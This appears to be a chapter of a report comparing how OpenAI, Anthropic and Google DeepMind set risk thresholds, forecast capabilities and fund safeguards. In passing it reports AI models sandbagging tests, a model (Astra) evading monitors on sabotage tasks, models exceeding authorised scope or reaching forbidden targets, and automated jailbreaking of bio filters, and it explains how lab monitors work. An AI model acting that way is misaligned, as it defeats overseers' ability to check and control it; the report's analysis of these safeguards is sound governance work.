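Google DeepMind made the opposite decision on persuasion within months. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the list of risks in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which already included weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The new entry covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Under the framework, the company identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

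In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic was still investigating cyber operations and had no threshold for them. It left out persuasion because it did not think anyone understood the subject well enough yet to support a commitment. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it added the risk that a model with wide access, which many people rely on, could sabotage important work.

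All three companies had access to much the same research on persuasion. They differed mainly in how well they wanted to understand a risk before making a promise about it.

### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 legal document includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

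One of the stories from 2018 shows how much the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues imagined criminals using AI to find software flaws and spread ransomware, forcing tens of millions of people to pay €300 each to recover their data. The ransoms alone would total several billion euros, which is well above the 2026 figure if the outbreak counts as one incident, but far below the 2025 figure. The assassination of the finance minister would fall short of both.

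OpenAI set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it uses other safety measures against smaller harms. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but harms below the threshold don't get the framework's main protection, the promise that adequate safeguards will be in place before release.

Lowering the threshold for deaths or financial losses does little to capture harms that build up slowly. The 2026 thresholds apply to a single incident, and a gradual loss of trust in elections may never produce an identifiable one. OpenAI's 2026 document names manipulation as a category, which covers harms that would probably not have met the thresholds.

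### The case for and against requiring measurement

A laboratory that insists on measuring risks before preparing for them may prepare only for those that are easiest to test. For example, some people may come to depend emotionally on a chatbot over several years, which tests run in the weeks before a release can't track. If the laboratory waits for a reliable measure, this dependence may be widespread before anyone is responsible for addressing it.

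The reply is that a risk nobody has measured cannot trigger a rule. If a company promised to withhold any model that was "too persuasive" without saying how it would measure persuasiveness, outsiders could never show that it had broken the promise, and managers who wanted to launch would find it easy to decide that they had kept it.

This reply is convincing for rules that stop a release, but much less so for decisions about what to study. A company can assign someone to a poorly measured danger, fund the work and set a deadline for proposing a test. It can even write a rule for when measurement fails. For example, OpenAI says that if it cannot overcome a model's sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), it will use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

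Most slow harms fail the criteria for severity or immediacy rather than the one for measurability. Researchers have measured persuasion, for example, but it still doesn't easily qualify, because its effects are seldom immediate and seldom reach thousands of deaths. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable rests on the assumption that society can usually notice a gradual harm and repair it in time. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt this, because a harm that looked easy to repair at first may be very hard to undo by the time people agree that it exists.

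## Forecasting when a risk arrives and setting thresholds

Once a laboratory has chosen which risks to prepare for, its staff need to know when each one calls for action. Many companies decide this using if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives an example from the company's first policy, in 2023. If a model gained enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

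An if-then commitment lets people plan together without agreeing on when a risk will arrive. One manager may expect dangerous models next year and another in ten years, but both can accept a rule about what to do when a test finds one. They still have to forecast, because safeguards take months to build and staff must start before a model becomes dangerous.

### The levels in use

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

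OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because thieves, insiders or the model itself could do harm before any customer uses it. The company removed its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its preparedness work.

Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, since 2023. At first an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to sets of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to decide which set a model needed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes two of these sets. ASL-2, the baseline, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

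In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, AI Safety Levels are only labels for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic had found it too rigid to list exact controls for future models, so it now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The others concern sabotage by misaligned systems and AI that automates research.

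Anthropic now presents much of what should happen at these thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In some areas, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

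The table compares the companies' levels for biological weapons, which most of them group with chemical ones.

| Level | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Strong security during development, and strong safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
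| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | At least ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| Google, Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | A review of the remaining risk before release |
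| Google, Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same review with a safety case, and a higher recommended level of security |

These companies compare the help a model gives with what people could do at a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023, and Google's baseline assumes no generative AI. If a company compared each model only with the one before, it could release ten in a row that each added a little help without any of them crossing a threshold.

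Most of these definitions are in words, and people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. According to METR, xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on numerical test scores, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a verbal definition, but a score is useful only if it reflects the actual danger. Since nobody has a test that reliably predicts whether a novice could make a weapon, a verbal definition supported by several kinds of evidence is probably the better choice in biology for now.

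Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are the hardest to write. Anthropic revised its threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had been difficult to apply. OpenAI has two tests for Critical self-improvement. A model meets one of them if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company that relied on this test alone would have been over the threshold for months before it could confirm the fact. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a research agent better than any human scientist.

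### From a biology test to a set of safeguards

OpenAI's High threshold for biology shows what a company has to do once a model reaches a set level of capability. Suppose tests suggest a new model could guide an untrained person through growing a known virus. Staff put the results in a capability report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached High.

If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned release. They choose safeguards for each, decide how to measure whether those safeguards work, and set the result that would be good enough. To show that the safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, OpenAI may argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when people try to trick it, or that monitors will catch users before they can do unacceptable harm. It can also limit access to people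 it has reason to trust, such as biologists at known institutions. Securing the model's weights is a separate requirement, because someone who stole them could undo the model's training to refuse.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection" in its safeguards. People as well as software would have to spot harmful use quickly enough to prevent the harm. If someone made 100 independent attempts to get dangerous help, even a model that refused 99% of such requests would have about a 63% chance of answering at least one. Monitoring helps because it can catch that person long before the hundredth attempt.

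Staff set all this out in the safeguards report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

### Early-warning tests

A laboratory study with human volunteers takes too long to repeat for every version of a model. Companies therefore run quick automated tests often and use slower studies to check what the results mean.

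Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss a high score afterwards. Slower studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, can include attempts by experts to misuse the model, tests by outside organisations, and work in a biology laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive when the automated results leave it unsure.

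Tests that are easy to run are more useful for showing that a model is below a risk threshold than for showing that it has reached one. For example, a model that cannot answer written questions about growing a virus is unlikely to be much use to a beginner in a laboratory. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds in its tests slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, experts judge how close it is to that level, and the company writes a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from the dangerous level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test proves too easy, but Google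 does not give figures for its safety margin, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is justified or merely convenient for the company.

Any test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because it shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Someone else may later get more out of it with better instructions or tools. To get closer to the model's full ability, OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, with almost no safety refusals and the best supporting software available, but it still treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound.

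Testers can also overlook basic techniques. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had left out techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities.

Google allows one exception to this worry about missed abilities, which is the use of AI for AI research. It does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into this than its own staff, so it can also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work.

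### How early the warning has to come

The warning margin depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* days, the company tests models every *t* days, and safeguards take *s* days to build. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level on one test and crosses it immediately afterwards. The company finds out *t* days later and needs another *s* days to finish the safeguards.

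In that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^((t+s)/d). If the company wants the safeguards ready before it reaches the dangerous level, it must set the warning level no higher than this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(t+s)/d)

METR measures one capability that doubles in roughly this way. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. A later correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days may be slightly too short. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both gave doubling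 times of about four months.

The table assumes tests every 60 days and safeguards that take 120 days to build. The last column assumes that danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a person 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Basis | Highest warning level | Warning for a 40-hour danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Close to METR's trend since 2019 | About 55% | 22 hours |
| 120 days | Later readings of about four months | About 35% | 14 hours |
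| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 25% | 10 hours |

The calculation is illustrative, and no company has published these values as its own. It assumes steady growth, but a company that trains a much larger model may see a sudden jump between two tests. It also works only for a capability that can be measured on a single scale. The ability to help a novice make a pathogen can't be measured that way, because it combines several skills, and a model with half of them may not help. Even time horizons are hard to measure at the top of the range. In May 2026 METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so it could not have reliably detected when a model reached the 22-hour warning level in the first row.

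In its first policy, Anthropic set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. But in its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect a model's abilities.

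In the same revision, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests. On the assumptions above, with a doubling time of 120 days, testing every 180 days instead of every 90 would lower the highest warning level from about 30% to 18%. Anthropic also required an assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so tests would come sooner when progress was fast. Better tests may well have justified the longer interval, but a company that tests less often needs a wider margin, and Anthropic no longer specified one.

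A company can gain more by building safeguards early than by testing more often. With a 120-day doubling time, continuous testing would raise the permitted warning level from 35% to 50%, and having the safeguards ready in advance would raise it to 71%. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before models reach its thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on ASL-3 when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need it.

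### Acting on what a company cannot rule out

Precautionary classification requires a developer to show that a model is below a risk threshold, instead of assuming so until evidence shows the model has crossed it. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the evidence was unclear, the model needed the stronger safeguards.

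Anthropic first applied ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not yet determined whether the model needed those protections, but it could no longer rule out that it did. It still released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

OpenAI made its forecast about biology on 18 June 2025, when Heidecke expected "some of the successors" of its o3 model to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, although it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

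On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 6 August, based on a few days of tests and experts' assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the next level, Critical, in a model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it acted on its own, including during training.

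On 1 September OpenAI classified the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had 208 days to prepare between the High and Critical classifications, only four weeks more than the 180 days for testing and building safeguards in the example above. A capability threshold also does not measure how a model tends to behave, and OpenAI withheld the later GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

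Some companies now write this kind of doubt into their rules. One of Google's Tracked Capability Levels applies when a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

The case for precaution is that an unnecessary safeguard costs the company money and makes the model refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, whereas leaving out a necessary one may lead to deaths. A company can also relax a safeguard later, but it cannot take back help it has already given to an attacker.

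The main drawback of precautionary classification is that it can replace finding out whether a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* records that the company treated this 2026 model as High in biology, as it had GPT-5.5. OpenAI would find it awkward to give a more capable model a lower classification than an earlier one, so it has little reason to run the study that would settle whether the newer model is High. Weak tests rule out less, so they also make precautionary classifications more common.

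Companies may find precaution easier when the safeguards already exist. When Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, the higher safety standard, ASL-3, was ready, and the company applied it in full. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a similarly uncertain threshold, for automating entry-level AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model could sabotage work, which was close to what the threshold would have required.

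### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasting was one of the aims of OpenAI's first framework in December 2023. In June 2025, the company forecast that its models would reach the High level in biology, and within a month it classified one as High. But OpenAI made both the forecast and the classification, and the classification meant only that it could not rule High out. The forecast correctly predicted OpenAI's decision, which was useful to anyone preparing for it, but the model may not have had High capability.

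*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial of 153 novices. The participants attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

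This result is only weak evidence that the companies were too cautious in 2025 and that models of that generation did not help novices finish the work. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripling it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

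The trial also used a slightly different baseline from OpenAI's threshold. Its comparison group had access to the internet of 2025, while OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. By the time the results appeared, companies had released more capable models, and the trial provides little evidence about them.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, points to a mistake in the other direction. It concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the people who set thresholds make the same mistake, they will place their warnings too late. Suppose a planner assumed a doubling time of 207 days and set the warning at 55% of the dangerous level,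 but the real doubling time was 89 days. The model would reach the dangerous level about 77 days after crossing the warning level, and in the worst case the safeguards would arrive more than three months too late.

The institute's finding is about benchmarks, though, and models can improve much faster at written tests than at helping beginners with hands-on laboratory work. Experts may have underestimated progress on the tests while companies overestimated progress in helping beginners. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models and many more people, and ask experts to predict the result beforehand.

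Companies could also make their forecasts easier to check. Heidecke named a family of models, but the published forecast gave no probability and no date after which it would count as wrong. If OpenAI had given, say, a 70% chance of a High model by the end of 2025, and similar estimates for later thresholds, outsiders could now compare its predictions with what happened. They would still need someone other than OpenAI to decide which models had reached each threshold.

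## Turning concerns into research plans, staff and computing budgets

Forecasting a risk helps a laboratory only if somebody starts building the safeguard in time. That person needs a problem specific enough to work on, colleagues, computing power and a deadline. Researchers learned how to define such problems about ten years ago, but companies have found it harder to provide the staff, computing power and deadlines.

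### Five research problems from 2016

In the mid-2010s much of the worry about AI concerned machines far cleverer than people, which gave an engineer very little to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, tried to change this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and used an office cleaning robot to explain five problems:

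- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot must learn from occasional feedback that it can throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
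- Distributional shift: habits the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper also suggested experiments, such as studying side effects by asking an agent to move a block through a room full of vases and seeing whether it avoided breaking them without being told to. In 2017 a DeepMind team built a set of similar small test environments, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and found that two leading learning algorithms could not solve them satisfactorily. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind made progress on oversight in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and needed feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

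*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave none of its problems an owner, a budget or a deadline, which is normal for a research paper. Researchers picked the problems that interested them, and progress was uneven. In August 2026 OpenAI still listed reward hacking, one of the paper's problems, among the behaviours that would create increasingly serious risk as models improved.

### Planning backwards from a threshold

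A research agenda usually starts from what people can study now, but a company can also start from a future danger and work backwards. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, did this in *The Checklist* (2024), which sets out the major goals a developer would have to reach for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the same reasoning to AI self-improvement. OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches the Critical threshold, so it says it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches the lower High threshold.

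Laboratory staff identify a capability threshold, list the safeguards a model will need when it crosses that threshold, estimate how long each safeguard will take to develop, and assign people and computing power to the work. They then subtract the development time from the date they expect a model to cross the threshold, which gives the latest date the work can safely start.

OpenAI has described one example, its monitoring system, in detail. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token, or fragment of text, the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it calls safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

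Suppose a laboratory expects a model to cross the threshold in 40 weeks and has no such system. The durations below are invented, but the order of the work is realistic.

| Task | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the monitor must catch, and how quickly | 4 weeks | Week 6 |
| Collect examples and train the detectors | 12 weeks | Week 10 |
| Connect the monitor to every relevant training run and test | 10 weeks | Week 22 |
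| Attack the monitor and repair the weaknesses | 8 weeks | Week 32 |
| Recruit and train on-call staff, alongside the other work | 16 weeks | Week 24 |

If three teams each keep one person on duty around the clock, they need about 13 full-time employees to cover the 504 hours a week, not allowing for holidays and illness. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A laboratory running its agents on 10,000 chips would therefore need about 2,000 more, and it may have to order them before the detectors exist.

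The plan has only six weeks to spare. If the model crosses the threshold two months early, managers must either delay the model or run it without a finished monitor. Deciding what the monitor must catch is the cheapest task, but the next three tasks in the table depend on it, so a company can waste months by leaving that decision until the danger is close.

Safeguards can also become less effective over time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, but laboratories that plan to rely on reading a model's reasoning still need to set a date for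 replacing that method as well as for introducing it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over those four years.

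The team wanted to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one and then run it at a large scale. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published that December, the team studied whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when the two disagreed. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was still short of its full ability. The result was encouraging because people supervising superhuman AI would also be the weaker party.

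Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

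OpenAI said it was integrating the group's members into its wider research to help meet its safety goals. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original announcement gives him some support, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to the problem for which it had promised the computing power. But that problem was the alignment of superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include filters and tests that OpenAI would have needed for its ordinary products anyway.

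The pledge was also too vague to check. According to Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of the total near the end. If OpenAI meant the last option, it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

The baseline also mattered, because a fixed amount of computing power could have become a very small share of OpenAI's supply as that supply grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its supply tripled annually. Even on a generous reading of the promise, in which the team received 20 units every year, its share would fall from a fifth in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. At five units a year, its share would end below 0.2%.

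Leike's public complaint and Kahn's reporting match closely enough that a shortfall is likely, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show otherwise. OpenAI could have made its pledge firmer by stating an amount for each year and naming who could refuse the team's requests.

OpenAI's managers cannot cut the monitoring budget without breaking a rule, because the company requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at Sol's level or above with tools. Spending on monitoring therefore rises with the amount of such work. Research that may take four years to produce anything lacks this protection because the next model can ship without it.

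### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic began publishing dated safety goals with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap covering security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. Anthropic wants its goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", and hopes publishing them will push departments to work together. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a version without the public redactions, so people outside the responsible teams can notice a missed deadline.

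The table combines the current goals with those in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the ones it has completed or changed.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how keeping customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no new dated goal |
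| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as complete on 8 July |
| Work out what very secure, isolated research systems would require | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Check that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find weaknesses in its safeguards better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
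| Investigate cyber misuse with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a roadmap, but the goals in the roadmap can change. The company says only that it will try to avoid weakening goals because it failed to meet them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that these are public goals, not commitments, and that Anthropic's remaining commitments are also weak.

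Flexibility has been useful at least once. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the work on isolated research systems by four and a half months and moved staff to general security improvements, which it thought would do more good. Under a fixed promise, they would have had to stay on the less valuable project. Outsiders could also see the old date, the new date and the reason for the change, which is far more than OpenAI disclosed about Superalignment.

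The alignment goal is more worrying. Anthropic retired it 18 days after the deadline and had no dated goal to replace it. The company had done much of the work. It had assessed models against the constitution (its public statement of how Claude should behave), and had used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in those assessments. But it tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

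That may mean the existing reviews work well. It could also mean that both methods miss the same faults, especially since Anthropic designed the new check to look for egregious problems that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic still expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, but it has no public deadline for them. It considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027.

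### Google DeepMind's research plan

Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to make the model behave well through robust training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they could not easily assess alone. This continues the search for scalable oversight from 2016. The second is to add monitoring and access controls that should limit the damage if training has failed. Interpretability and better estimates of a model's uncertainty would strengthen both defences, and the results would eventually support a safety case.

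Google DeepMind explains how the pieces of alignment research fit together much better than Anthropic's roadmap does. But its explanation is a technical argument, which an outsider cannot use to tell whether a particular project is late. The company also favours methods that it could add quickly to current training systems if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected. This is sensible when forecasts are poor, because a schedule planned backwards from the wrong year can leave a laboratory with half-finished safeguards. The company still needs dates for the engineering, since even a simple method takes time to install and test.

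### The safeguards OpenAI had not specified

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had described safeguards for High models, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical ones.

OpenAI had reasons to wait before listing controls. Engineers design better controls when they know what a model can do, and a list written in 2025 might have become outdated. OpenAI was also busy with the nearer threshold, High. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that new models could be High in cybersecurity. In its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI repeated the definition of a Critical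 cyber model almost word for word and promised safety measures suited to each model's capability, but the section on safety mitigations did not list them by level.

On 7 August 2026, nearly 16 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI listed the controls required for work on Astra to continue during the partial pause. They included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had defined stronger requirements since the Hugging Face incident in July and had begun to introduce them. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the strictest requirements and could continue, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

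OpenAI had substantial safeguards in place when it formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) divides the danger into attackers using the model and the model acting without authority. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse attackers' requests, and in the company's tests of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July incident. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restarted its largest training run only after new security requirements were in place.

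Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when the rule took effect. If it took effect only at formal classification, OpenAI did not need to halt, because it had already specified controls. But if OpenAI had applied precautionary classification, as it had with earlier models at the High level, the duty to halt would have begun in August. OpenAI could then have avoided a full halt only by arguing that the list it published on 7 August already met a Critical standard.

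OpenAI revised the plan during the emergency. It replaced a general halt with separate decisions about each piece of work, and wrote much of the standard while the model was already in development. This was a real restriction, which the company said came at great cost and delay to its research, so "bypassed" would be too harsh. But the framework was meant to have this planning done earlier. Without a standard written in advance, outsiders also had no independent way to judge whether refusing 91.5% of those requests was enough.

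OpenAI had not finished turning these emergency measures into a permanent rule when it classified Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gave early guidelines and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

### AI systems that do safety research

Laboratories increasingly hope that AI will speed up this work. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned around this in 2023, and the company now expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. If safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research, a company might keep its safeguards ahead of its models even when forecasts are too slow.

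Anthropic has some evidence for this from one narrow task. It built an automated system to find ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and compared its results with those of outsiders who had competed for rewards between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks or months.

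This is an impressive result, though Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself. The task also suits automation unusually well. An attack either gets a prohibited answer or does not, so the system can try thousands of ideas and quickly identify which work. Someone checking whether a model has hidden aims gets no such clear signal, and may not know what a correct answer would look like.

When AI automates only some of the tasks in a project, the remaining tasks limit how much faster the project can go. Suppose a safeguard takes 20 weeks to build, and AI can do 14 weeks of that work ten times faster. People still need the other six weeks for approvals, installation and careful checking. The project would then take 7.4 weeks, about 2.7 times faster than before, and no further improvement in the AI could make it more than 3.3 times faster. If new models started arriving five times as quickly,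 the laboratory would still fall behind. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that installation can be the slow part, because staff had to move and secure many workloads before resuming them.

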